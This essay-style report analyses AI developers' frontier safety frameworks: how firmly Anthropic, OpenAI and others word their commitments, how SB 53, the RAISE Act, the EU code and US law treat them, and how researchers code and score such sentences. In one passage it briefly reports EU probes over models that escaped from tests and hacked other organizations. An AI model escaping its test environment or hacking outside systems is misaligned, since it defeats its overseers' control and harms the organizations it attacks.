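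Opinions also differ on how others would react to a pause. Williams and Freund thought a pause would have been a credible warning. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants one as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer of an international deal is serious. Karnofsky fears that if a company paused before it could prove the danger, it would look deluded and lose influence, although he accepts that a unilateral pause might be right in some future circumstances.

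Even if all four claims are true, they are reasons only against promises to stop. A company does not let careless rivals take the lead by promising to publish a report or pay for an outside review. A law that applied to every developer would also avoid most of the problem, at least within one country. According to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei now wants legislation "blocking the training or deployment" of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Such a law would be close to the rule Anthropic had set for itself, but would also bind its competitors.

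### Whether an honest plan is better

The remaining objection to binding language is that a promise the company will not keep is worse than an honest plan. Williams and Freund came to agree. They first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0, because without the promise to pause, Anthropic seemed more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after considering Anthropic's three options. It could have kept the promise and paused, and by its own account lost its ability to do safety research. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and offer risk reports and a roadmap instead. They thought this last option was the best.

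Their argument assumes that Anthropic would not have paused. Even before the change, they doubted that it would. Anthropic gave this assumption some support when it said that one company might be unable to achieve the safeguards required at higher levels. It could have defined those levels loosely enough to make compliance easy, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

Mowshowitz agreed that announcing the change early was better than quietly breaking the promise later, but he objected to Anthropic then calling its new policy a set of commitments. He thought "intending" would be more honest. The objection is too harsh when applied to clauses that Anthropic can still breach, such as the one on publishing risk reports, but fairer as a complaint about tone. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that the company was making "any kind of U-turn", which is hard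 to reconcile with the claim that it was openly acknowledging that it could not keep a promise.

Williams and Freund thought Anthropic could still make promises it could keep, such as minimum staffing or investment for the goals on its roadmap, or a rule that the board must approve the release of models above a certain level of capability. They also feared that other companies would use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without offering anything in return. The evidence since then is mixed. In April, Meta and Google DeepMind strengthened more commitments than they weakened, while xAI and Naver did the opposite that summer.

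### Promises that depend on competitors

Several designs fall between a fixed rule and a mere plan, and Anthropic now uses most of them.

| Design | Objection it answers | Objection it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Delay if clearly ahead in automating research | Pausing hands the field to careless rivals | Anthropic judges its own lead, and owes nothing in a close race |
| Match competitors that have all contained the risk | Pausing hands the field to careless rivals | One careless competitor releases Anthropic from the duty |
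| Adopt a competitor's better safeguard if the cost is similar | Fixed lists of safeguards go out of date | Anthropic only has to make a significant effort, and need not delay |
| Follow a fixed procedure with an open outcome | Tests are too uncertain for fixed thresholds | Anthropic can follow every step and still release a dangerous model |
| Explain any departure | Soft terms hide retreat | Explaining may be much cheaper than complying |

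Appendix A of the policy contains the three promises about competitors. Two of them can require a delay, but only if Anthropic has a highly capable model or, in one case, is about to have one. Neither requires anything in a close race with one careless company, which is probably the case that worries people most. Suppose that Anthropic and two competitors are all close to automating AI research, and that one competitor has strong safeguards and the other has weak ones. The first promise doesn't require a delay because Anthropic isn't clearly ahead. The second would require Anthropic to match the careful competitor only if all its competitors could show that they had contained the risk, and the one with weak safeguards can't.

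Anthropic needs "clear evidence" of its lead or "strong evidence" of its competitors' safety, but it acknowledges that it will often lack the information. Karnofsky said a company can hardly know what safeguards its competitors apply to unreleased models. He did not want a rule that made Anthropic pause whenever it lacked such evidence, because that could force a costly pause that nobody thought wise.

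If every developer adopted the promise to match safe competitors, they could all keep it whether they were all safe or all unsafe, because nobody would have to act first. Irving's trial pause addresses this by having a company stop first and then check whether others follow. The company would still have to decide what counts as following. Irving pointed out that any conditional pause requires companies to act on ambiguous evidence about each other, which they are not used to doing, so such promises may be no easier to obtain than an unconditional pause.

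The promise to adopt better safeguards is more modest and more likely to apply. If a competitor introduced a clearly better way to stop the theft of model weights, and Anthropic could copy it at similar cost, Anthropic would have to make a significant effort to match it. Williams and Freund welcomed this clause and hoped other companies would copy it, but it does not address dangers that no company has yet learned to control.

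### Fixed procedures and duties to explain

Anthropic makes firmer commitments about procedure. In each risk report, it must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, and it must say so when it thinks a model poses significant risks, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. Karnofsky argued that staff can be more candid in such a report because a worrying conclusion no longer forces the company to stop. This is a reasonable answer to the problem of distorted assessments, but it depends on Anthropic giving up the commitment to stop. Even the yearly outside check on the policy will cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

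Anthropic's duty to explain is strictest when it goes ahead partly because competitors would impose similar risks anyway. If it also judges the risk from AI across the industry to be high, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how that comparison affected its decision, and what benefits it expects from continuing. It must also report "the steps we took" to warn the public and encourage regulation.

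The new clause's reporting requirement is weaker than the requirement it replaced. The old exception would have required Anthropic to invest significantly in making the case to the US government. Anthropic now only has to report its efforts, so it could comply by honestly stating that it had made none, though that would be embarrassing.

### A delay that no promise required

In November 2026, Anthropic slowed down although no promise clearly required it to. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's announcement that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He said no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic might extend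 the delay if it was not satisfied by January, and that it was moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security work.

This is some of the best evidence for Karnofsky's view that a company can act cautiously without binding itself. Hubinger had predicted a substantial chance that Anthropic's commitments would force it to pause, and Habryka set up a prediction market on the question, where the probability had fallen to about 0% by April. Mowshowitz had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Six weeks is borderline for an extended period, and the cost is hard for outsiders to judge, though Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement.

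The delay also shows the limits of acting without a promise. Anthropic announced it on 30 November, after it had begun, so no competitor or government could have planned for it in advance. Anthropic could also have resumed training the next day without breaking a commitment.

Amodei did make one new promise in the same essay. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic "will not apply that model to research aimed at improving the capabilities" of later models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the offer inadequate. He assumed six generations of models for the sake of argument, over which the waits would total at most 84 days. The 60 to 90 days per generation that Amodei suggested for the whole industry would total 360 to 540 days.

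Häggström is right that 14 days is very little time, but this is one of Anthropic's better-worded promises. It specifies the length of the wait, applies whatever competitors do, and does not depend on a test for dangerous capabilities. An employee who saw the model doing such research on day ten would know that Anthropic had broken the promise. However, Anthropic still decides which models advance the frontier, and because it adopted the wait "as an experiment", it can presumably end it at any time.

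## How law treats each kind of statement

A developer that drops a promise like Anthropic's 14-day wait mostly risks embarrassment. But since January 2026, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has required large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish to comply with it. Older American rules on advertising, securities and contracts also treat promises differently from descriptions, though they don't all distinguish the two in the same way.

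### California's two duties

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. None of these companies may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risks or how it manages them. Those that also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year must "write, implement, comply with," and publish a framework for managing these risks, and may not mislead people about whether they follow it.

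The duty to comply applies most clearly to obligations, because a company meets it by doing what its framework requires. The ban on false statements applies to claims, which can be checked against the facts. If a developer's framework says it will test every model for hacking ability, releasing an untested model breaks the duty to comply, even if the developer says nothing about the release. A developer that falsely says it tested a model breaks the ban on false statements, even if its framework never called for a test.

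The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and "reasonable under the circumstances", but the duty to comply has no such exception. A developer whose staff reasonably but wrongly believed they had finished a required test could use the exception to defend saying so, but not to defend failing to finish. Austin's point that a sincere promise can still be broken therefore has some legal force in California. Legislators added the exception while amending the bill, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, and also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million.

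Both rules apply whenever a large developer releases a new model. The developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, say how far outside evaluators were involved, and describe the other steps it took to fulfill its framework. It can do all of this in a system card. A developer that skipped a required step must either admit this, omit it and risk making the report misleading, or lie about it.

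The penalty is now at most $1 million per violation, depending on severity. A company with yearly sales of $50 billion takes in that much in less than 11 minutes. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The law doesn't specify how to count violations, so a safeguard that lapsed for a month might be one violation or many.

The law also protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report to the Attorney General what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law by their company. They don't have to show that the violation was dangerous. This makes a broken framework rule easier to report than a vague worry about safety, provided the rule is definite enough for an employee to tell that the company broke it.

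### How to comply with a "may"

It is unclear what "comply with" means when a framework describes or permits something instead of promising it. The clauses below come from the framework OpenAI published in May 2026 to meet the California law.

| Clause | Kind | What would count as failing to comply |
|---|---|---|
| "Material updates will be presented to the Safety and Security Committee" | Obligation | Making a material update without showing it to the committee |
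| "Model weights are protected through encryption (at rest and in transit)" | Practice statement | Leaving unreleased weights unencrypted, if descriptions bind |
| "The program is structured to protect critical assets" | Capability language | Probably nothing short of dismantling the program |
| "We may solicit and obtain input from external experts" | Discretion clause | Nothing |

There is a good argument that practice statements are legally binding. The statute defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols", and a protocol is something people follow. It requires developers to describe how they approach ten topics and then to comply with the framework they wrote. If only sentences with "will" counted, a company could escape the duty to comply by writing everything in the present tense. The statute also requires courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its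 purposes.

A developer could reply that the legislature's stated intent was "to create more transparency" and that a court should not penalize a company for breaking a rule it never clearly wrote. No published ruling has settled the question.

The question matters less in practice for specific descriptions, because the ban on false statements may also cover them. If OpenAI stopped encrypting its weights but left the sentence saying it does so on its website, the Attorney General could argue either that OpenAI was not following its framework or that it was misleading the public. The second argument would have to overcome the good-faith exception, and OpenAI might say that it made the statement only once, when it was true.

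Neither rule covers the discretion clause. One of the ten topics is "using third parties" to assess risks and safeguards, and OpenAI mainly says that it "may" ask them to. The Attorney General could object that this hardly describes an approach, but the word "approaches" is vague. The law also gives developers some discretion by requiring them to review their frameworks every year but update them only "as appropriate".

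Courts would presumably read these documents with some common sense. For example, OpenAI's framework says that the company maintains "27/7/365" incident response. Literal compliance is impossible, so a court would presumably read this as a typo for "24/7/365."

### New York's version

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 it does not yet bind anyone.

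The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of California's text, including the duty to comply, the ban on false statements and the good-faith exception. But it requires a developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. A statement such as "We may consult experts" would do little to meet New York's requirement.

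The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the original figures were $10 million and $30 million. The act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write rules to implement it. California's law gives no agency a comparable general power over frameworks, so New York may be the first state to specify how detailed a framework must be.

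### What signatories of the EU code will do

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable models, and a voluntary code explains how they can meet them. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) fairly consistently uses different verbs for commitments and suggestions. Signatories "will" give companies that build on their models the information they need, normally within 14 days of a request, and a signatory that ignored a request would break the code. Signatories "are encouraged to consider" making some of this information public, but they can decline without breaking the code.

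The code also defines "appropriate", a word NASA tells its engineers to avoid. A measure is appropriate if it is "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing systemic risk. According to the code, this will often require at least the state of the art. The definition is broad, but it lets a regulator compare a company with the rest of the field instead of accepting the company's own preference.

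Under the firmest clause, signatories will "only proceed" with developing, selling or using a model if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. Each company sets and applies its own criteria, but it must define measurable risk tiers for the main dangers, include a safety margin, and justify its decision to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

The European Commission lists 28 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The other five of the twelve developers with frameworks, including Meta, are not on the list.

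OpenAI says its May 2026 framework is also the public summary of the framework it keeps under the code. The summary is looser than the code in several places.

| Subject | The code | OpenAI's public framework |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter tests between full assessments | Signatories "will continuously" assess risks, including with such tests | "we may from time to time conduct" them |
| Reports on the most capable models | "will provide" an updated report "at least every six months" | "will in any event determine whether to update" the report every six months |
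| Exception for unchanged models | Capabilities and tendencies "have not changed" | Capabilities "have not materially changed" |
| Exception when a better model is coming | They "will place" it on the market within a month | "we plan to release" it within a month |

A loose summary of the code doesn't change OpenAI's commitments as a signatory. OpenAI must also give the AI Office its full, unredacted framework, which may use firmer language, but outsiders can't check whether it does.

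A company can break the code without necessarily breaking the law, and following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the AI Act. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that, since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able under the act itself to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. For the company with $50 billion in sales, 3% would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation.

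The Commission has not announced a fine under these powers. On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January, over the models that escaped from tests and hacked other organizations. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies.

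The outcome of these cases may depend on what the rules cover. The AI Act exempts research, and lawyers have questioned whether the Act covers incidents that happened during testing. The code appears broader, because signatories agree to manage risks throughout a model's life, including development. But if the research exemption applies, the Commission may have no power to fine a company for breaking that part of the code.

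### Deceptive promises and unsupported claims

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has policed companies' statements about themselves for decades. Under its 1983 policy on deception, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The company need not intend to mislead, and a literally true statement can still be deceptive if it gives a false overall impression.

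The FTC has applied this test to broken promises. In 2004 it accused Gateway Learning, which sold the reading program Hooked on Phonics, of renting out customers' personal information without their consent after promising not to. Gateway had then rewritten its privacy policy and applied the new terms to information it already held. The FTC called the broken promise deceptive and the retroactive change unfair. A developer can probably still weaken its framework for future models, but it would face greater legal risk if it applied the weaker terms to people who had already relied on the old ones.

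Capability claims need evidence because a company that makes an objective claim about a product implies that it has a reasonable basis for it. In 2025 the FTC brought a case against Workado, which advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found that the tool was 53% accurate on general text. Saying that a safeguard is "designed to block attacks" could also be risky, even if it is true of the designers' purpose, because the FTC could argue that consumers would take it to mean that the safeguard works.

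The FTC protects consumers, however, and would have to show that the statement mattered to them. Someone choosing a chatbot may care a lot about privacy but very little about who reviews a risk report. The FTC also usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It obtains an order and seeks penalties if the company violates that order, as it did with Facebook, which agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019.

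### SolarWinds and the risk of saying "we do"

Securities law treats practice statements more harshly than promises. The clearest example is *SEC v. SolarWinds*. SolarWinds made software for managing computer networks, and hackers linked to Russia used it to get into the systems of companies and government agencies. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued SolarWinds and its head of information security, Timothy Brown, for misleading investors about the company's cyber defenses.

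In July 2024, Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case. He rejected the claims about press releases, blog posts and podcasts in which the company praised its own commitment to security, because such remarks were puffery, the legal term for statements too general for a reasonable investor to rely on. He also rejected the claim that the company's warnings to investors about cyberattacks were inadequate.

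In SEC v. SolarWinds, the judge let the SEC continue with its fraud claims about a "Security Statement" on the company's website. SolarWinds had said there, in the present tense, that it enforced complex passwords and limited employees' access to what they needed. The SEC alleged that many employees had administrator rights they didn't need and that one password was "solarwinds123". The judge did not treat the statements as puffery because investors could, at least in principle, check them against the facts.

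The ruling established only that the allegations, if true, could amount to fraud. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025, so no court decided whether SolarWinds had lied. The agency said that dropping the case did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. Other judges may follow Engelmayer's reasoning if they find it persuasive, but they don't have to.

By this reasoning, "we are committed to safety" carries little legal risk for a developer that sells shares, while "we encrypt all model weights" could make it liable if false. The risk of a promise falls somewhere between the two. In a 2017 case against Hewlett-Packard, the federal appeals court that covers California held that the chief executive's violation of the company's ethics code did not by itself mean the company had misled investors. The court reasoned that publishing rules is not the same as claiming that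 everyone follows them. A developer that broke a "will" statement in its framework could make the same argument, unless it had also told investors that it was complying.

The law gives statements of aim and belief only partial protection. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an opinion can mislead investors if the speaker doesn't hold it or leaves out important facts about its basis. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. A developer that says "we believe our safeguards are adequate" without having tested them could mislead investors in a similar way.

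A company's state of mind matters more in securities fraud cases than under California's law or the FTC's test. In the main kind of securities fraud case, the SEC or an investor must show that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. California's good-faith exception covers an honest statement only if it was also reasonable, and the FTC's test has no such exception.

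### Promises that contract law ignores

In contract law, a statement that leaves performance entirely up to the person making it is an illusory promise, which is not legally a promise. If a developer says only that it "may" test a model, a customer who paid for access because of that statement could not sue over a missing test.

A right to amend the rules does not always make a promise illusory. In 1986 Pacific Bell told its managers that it would offer them job security unless changes materially affected its business plan. It ended the policy six years later, and some managers sued. The California Supreme Court ruled in *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000) that an employer could end such a policy after a reasonable time, with reasonable notice and without taking away benefits employees had already earned. The promise was still real while it lasted. Much the same could be true of a framework its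 developer can revise.

Most readers of a safety framework have no contract with the developer about it. In 2004 a federal court in North Dakota rejected a contract claim by airline passengers who said Northwest had broken its privacy policy by sharing their data. One reason was that broad statements of company policy don't usually create contracts. A large customer could avoid this problem by writing the safety commitments it cares about into its agreement with the developer.

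### Two documents, two kinds of promise

The California duty to comply applies to "a frontier AI framework", and OpenAI says its Frontier Governance Framework "is our Frontier AI Framework" under the state's law. In its announcement, OpenAI said the older Preparedness Framework includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". Anthropic made a similar division in December 2025, when it published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary.

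OpenAI's legal framework defines its top tier for hacking ability in almost the same words as the Critical level in the Preparedness Framework, but it leaves out the rule that OpenAI must halt further development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards. Its nearest equivalent to that rule is a statement that a model whose risks are acceptable "may be approved for continued development". If OpenAI kept training a Critical model without specifying adequate safeguards, it would break its voluntary rule, but the Attorney General would struggle to find a legal rule it had broken. The legal framework also lacks the clause on misalignment safeguards on which the allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex is based.

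The statute requires only one framework, and a court would probably accept the document a company had published to meet that requirement. But OpenAI's label might not decide which document counts, because the statute defines a framework by its content, and the Preparedness Framework also contains protocols for managing catastrophic risks. OpenAI also says the two documents "together describe" its practices, and refers readers to the older one for details of how it governs releases.

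The ban on false claims is harder to avoid because it covers statements about managing catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them, including in a voluntary policy, a system card or an interview. If OpenAI broke a rule in its Preparedness Framework and then falsely said it had followed it, the false statement could violate SB 53 even though the rule was voluntary.

There is a reasonable case for keeping two documents. OpenAI's voluntary framework uses a different definition of catastrophic harm and does not depend on a legal threshold for computing power. A company may also be willing to try an ambitious rule only if getting it wrong isn't illegal. But with two documents, the legal duty to comply probably doesn't cover some of the most demanding promises, and a casual reader could easily assume that the law enforces all of them.

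### Does the law reward weak rules?

California could penalize a developer that promised outside tests and then skipped one, but not a developer that skipped the same test after writing only that it "may" use outside testers. For this reason, a lawyer would probably advise either company to write "may".

This is a serious flaw in any law that punishes companies for breaking rules they write themselves. The size of the effect is uncertain. A $1 million penalty is trivial for the largest developers, though they may worry more about an official finding that they broke the law. The evidence so far is ambiguous. The Future of Life Institute saw some frameworks become fuller as legal deadlines approached, and many were vague before any law applied.

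One remedy is to prescribe what a framework must contain. California prescribes topics, so a company must address outside testing but can say very little about it. The EU code goes much further. Signatories must carry out certain tests whatever their own frameworks say, so they gain little by softening passages that the code requires anyway. The code also requires a "state-of-the-art" framework, which it defines as going beyond accepted best practice. METR (2025) marked up its model framework to show which passages come from the code, which from SB 53 and which from neither.

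The ban on misleading statements also helps, since a company with a soft framework can't safely advertise it as a firm one. But the ban may encourage silence. A commenter on the forum post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued that companies now have a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. The good-faith exception reduces that danger, and companies can't stay silent in the reports they must publish with each model. The concern is still fair for blog posts and interviews, where developers have often been most candid.

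California also requires a developer to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to its framework. This makes it more awkward to replace "will" with "may", but does not address a framework that used "may" from the start. New York's new office could address such frameworks after 1 January by ruling that a developer has not described its handling of outside testing "in detail" unless it states who will test which models, and when.

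## Classifying and scoring the sentences in a safety document

Before New York's new office could rule on whether a framework is detailed enough, its staff would have to sort many sentences consistently. Zhu traced between 17 and 73 commitments from each earlier version of a framework, leaving out sentences that only define terms or describe risks. Researchers who rank developers also have to sort sentences this way. Two careful readers can easily disagree about a sentence, so readers of a ranking need to know what rules the researchers followed and how often they agreed with each other.

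### A method two people could use

A researcher could sort a document into the five kinds of statement as follows:

1. Save a dated copy, because developers sometimes replace a file without changing its version number.
2. Split the text into single claims, keeping each condition with the action that depends on it.
3. Set aside definitions, general descriptions of risk and duties that fall on other people.
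4. Assign each remaining claim to one kind by asking what event after publication would break it.
5. For each obligation, record its ten parts, from who owes the duty to who may amend it. Write "none" where the document gives none.
6. Have a second person repeat steps 4 and 5 without seeing the first person's answers. Report how often the two agreed, and only then settle the differences.

Splitting a sentence into separately labelled parts takes judgment. Naver wrote in 2024 that "Our goal is to have AI systems evaluated quarterly", but added that if a system's performance had increased sixfold, "they will be assessed even before the three-month term is up". The first half states an aim and the second an obligation with a clear trigger, so a single label for the whole sentence would be wrong about one of them.

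The totals also depend on how finely a researcher splits the text. Zhu measured the share of changes that developers had failed to identify clearly in their own accounts of a revision. It was 64% when Zhu counted individual commitments but 49% for whole sections, because a section counted as clearly identified if the developer had clearly identified any one change in it.

Coders need to take particular care with conditions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls "if-then commitments" a key part of frameworks. Under these commitments, a developer must respond in a specific way when a model reaches a threshold that the developer set in advance. A coder who scored the response without its condition would make the developer seem to have promised far more than it did.

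A subtler problem is deciding whether the items in a list are part of a commitment. Zhu treated a list introduced by "including" as part of the commitment's scope, and one introduced by "such as" or "e.g." as only illustration. OpenAI says it protects unreleased model weights with "access controls (e.g., multi-factor authentication, multi-party approval, and detailed logging)". By Zhu's rule, OpenAI could stop requiring multi-party approval without contradicting this statement. The rule is reasonable, but probably few framework writers choose between "including" and "e.g." with that distinction in mind.

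Recording each part of an obligation can reveal gaps even when the verb is firm. Amazon says the team testing a model "will report to Amazon senior leadership any evaluation that exceeds" a critical threshold. The team has the duty, the act is reporting, and the trigger is a result above the threshold. Amazon names the recipients as the senior vice president for the model's development team, the chief security officer and legal counsel. But the clause sets no deadline, so a team that waited three months to report a dangerous result could argue that it had complied.

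### Ten sentences from seven developers

The table below applies the method to ten sentences. Four come from the Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI published in May 2026. Zhu quotes the sentences from Anthropic, Naver and xAI, and *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes those from Amazon, Cohere and Microsoft. Anthropic, Microsoft, Naver and xAI have since replaced the versions of their documents used here.

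| Developer | Words | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2026 | The framework is "designed to meet the baseline legal requirements" | Capability language | It states a purpose |
| OpenAI, 2026 | An incident "may be detected through various channels" | Capability language | It says how OpenAI could learn of an incident |
| Cohere, 2025 | "We identify risks by first assessing potential risks arising from our models' capabilities" | Practice statement | It describes a routine, and Cohere could be at fault for letting the description go out of date |
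| Naver, 2024 | "Our goal is to have AI systems evaluated quarterly" | Statement of aim | Naver could miss a quarter without breaking its word |
| xAI, December 2025 | "We plan to add additional thresholds tied to other benchmarks" | Statement of aim | xAI could change its plan |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle" | Discretion clause | OpenAI chooses when to assess |
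| OpenAI, 2026 | After an incident, "we may also conduct a retrospective if needed" | Discretion clause | Holding one and not holding one both fit |
| Microsoft, 2025 | The framework is "subject to" company procedures, "including independent internal audit" | Obligation | Microsoft would break it by exempting the framework from audit |
| Amazon, 2025 | The team "will report to Amazon senior leadership any evaluation that exceeds" a threshold | Obligation | The team would break it by keeping such a result to itself |
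| Anthropic, 2025 | "In the security context, we will delete model weights" | Obligation | Anthropic would break it by keeping the weights once the trigger, given earlier in the policy, had occurred |

The Anthropic sentence shows why coders need to see the surrounding text. Deletion was a last resort for when Anthropic could not otherwise contain the risk, but the sentence alone sounds as if Anthropic planned to delete all its models.

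Microsoft's sentence was one of the two hardest to classify. It contains no "will" or "must", so one coder could reasonably call it a practice statement, a report of what Microsoft already does. Another could say that it gives auditors authority over the framework while the framework is in force. The second reading fits better, because people use "subject to" for rules, as in "all bags are subject to search". But security staff don't have to search every bag, and Microsoft's auditors might never look at the framework. The coder should therefore record a narrow duty to keep the framework open to audit.

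Zhu avoided such decisions by ranking wording on four levels. The top level contains "must", "will", "commit to" and all present-tense statements of practice. The second contains "intend to", "aim to" and "expect to", the third "may", "could" and "consider", and the lowest "recommend" and "encourage". This is easier to apply consistently, but it gives Cohere's description of how it identifies risks the same rank as Anthropic's promise to delete a model. A researcher could instead mark every present-tense claim, so that readers can recalculate the totals under either rule.

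The other hard case was OpenAI's sentence about when risk assessment "may take place". The "may" could describe when assessments tend to happen, or it could leave OpenAI free to choose. It helps to ask who controls the event. OpenAI can't choose how it will first hear of an incident, so the "may" in its sentence about incidents describes possibilities. But it does choose when to assess a model, and could skip a stage without contradicting the sentence about risk assessment, so that sentence is a discretion clause. The coder should also note that another sentence limits this freedom, because it says models covered by the framework "undergo a suite of scalable evaluations" before deployment.

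### Measuring agreement

Suppose that coders A and B each classify the same 100 claims, with these results:

| Kind | A's total | B's total | Claims both put here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability language | 20 | 18 | 15 |
| Practice statement | 30 | 24 | 20 |
| Statement of aim | 10 | 12 | 9 |
| Discretion clause | 15 | 14 | 12 |
| Obligation | 25 | 32 | 22 |
| All | 100 | 100 | 78 |

They agree on 78 claims. However, they would have agreed on some even if each had handed out the same number of labels at random. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

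κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of claims on which they agreed, 0.78, and pₑ is the share on which they would be expected to agree by chance. Capability language contributes 0.20 × 0.18 = 0.036 to pₑ. The other four kinds add 0.072, 0.012, 0.021 and 0.080, so pₑ is 0.221. Kappa is therefore (0.78 − 0.221) / (1 − 0.221), or about 0.72. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

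Zhu used a closely related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, and cited Krippendorff's view that a score below 0.667 is too low even for tentative conclusions. If the same limit applied to kappa, A and B's score would narrowly pass. A found six more practice statements and seven fewer obligations than B, so they probably read present-tense sentences differently. A clearer rule for those sentences might remove much of the disagreement.

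Chance-corrected measures such as alpha can look low despite high raw agreement when one answer is much more common than the others. In one of Zhu's checks, Claude models recoded 249 disputed rows without seeing the earlier codes. They agreed with Zhu about whether a change was material on 93% of the rows, but alpha was only 0.43. About 93% of the changes were material, so two coders guessing in those proportions would have agreed about 87% of the time (0.93² + 0.07²). Researchers should therefore publish both the raw agreement and the corrected figure.

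Some researchers publish neither an agreement statistic nor each rater's original labels. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, had two people independently assess 12 tools that claim to check whether an AI system complies with the EU's AI Act. They computed no agreement statistic because the task was small, and reported only the labels that the two settled on afterward. Those labels may well be right, but readers can't tell how many the two people initially disagreed on.

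### SaferAI's scores for twelve frameworks

Sorting sentences shows how firmly a developer has committed itself, but not whether its framework covers the right things. Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues at SaferAI tried to judge both in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They drew up 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and scored 12 frameworks on each.

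The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. A framework scores 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. It gets 10% for barely mentioning a subject, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one.

The researchers scored "we may consider" lower than "we will" because they think a framework should let outsiders examine a company's plans before a danger arises. For some criteria, they also gave credit for outside audits, since auditors can check what a company does even if it has made no firm public promise.

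One researcher scored the first three groups of criteria and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores. This method is weaker than independent coding because a reviewer who has seen a score is likely to be influenced by it. But the team published its quotations and reasoning for all 780 scores, so readers can check them.

| Developer | Identifying risks | Analyzing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall |
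|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
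| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Composite of the best scores | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, which the researchers describe as aspirational. But a composite of the highest score any developer achieved on each criterion reaches 54%, three times the median, so most developers could improve a lot by copying their peers. The gap is widest in governance, where developers could borrow long-standing practices from other industries, such as risk committees and internal audits.

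For 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a developer outside the five that the researchers considered the leaders in capability. SaferAI's team suggested that this could be because companies with weaker models face less pressure to follow their rules, so they can write ambitious ones more easily. G42's third place calls for some caution because SaferAI, as the researchers disclosed, had helped write its framework, which was therefore likely to cover what SaferAI looks for.

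### How Meta finished ahead of Google DeepMind

Other assessments put Google DeepMind above Meta. AI Lab Watch, for example, gave DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Those assessments also counted things like safety research and model cards, whereas SaferAI looked only at the frameworks.

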